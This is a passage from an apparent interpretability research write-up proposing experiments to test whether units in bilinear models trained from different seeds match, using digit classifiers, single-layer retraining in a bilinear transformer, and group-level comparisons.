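The digit classifiers would be the next step, and would require little more than retraining existing models. Multiplying the embedding into $W$ and $V$, and the final layer into $P$, expresses every unit in terms of pixels and digit scores. Two adjustments would make the comparison fairer:

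- Some pixels are almost always blank, so weights on them hardly affect the output. Replacing each dot product $w\cdot w'$ with $w^\top\Sigma w'$, where $\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the images, gives such pixels almost no weight.
- Adding the same amount to all ten digit scores doesn't change the classifier's probabilities, so one should subtract the mean from each output column before comparing it.

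With only ten outputs, even random output columns have an average absolute cosine of about 0.26, so the shuffled baseline would be particularly important.

For a language model, one could randomize the weights of a single MLP layer in a trained bilinear transformer and retrain only that layer from several seeds. The rest of the model stays fixed, so all the runs share the same input and output coordinates, and their weights can be compared directly. This would also remove the disagreement that Brown and colleagues traced to earlier layers. The last step would be to train whole models from different seeds. Their units would have to be compared by their activations, using one set of text to pair the units and another to measure how well the pairs agree.

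If few units match one to one, it would still be worth comparing small groups of units. Any group of bilinear units is a small bilinear layer, so the formula for comparing functions applies to it. Two runs might each have five units with nearly the same gate row but combine them differently. The two groups could then have a similarity close to 1 even though their units would score poorly one by one.
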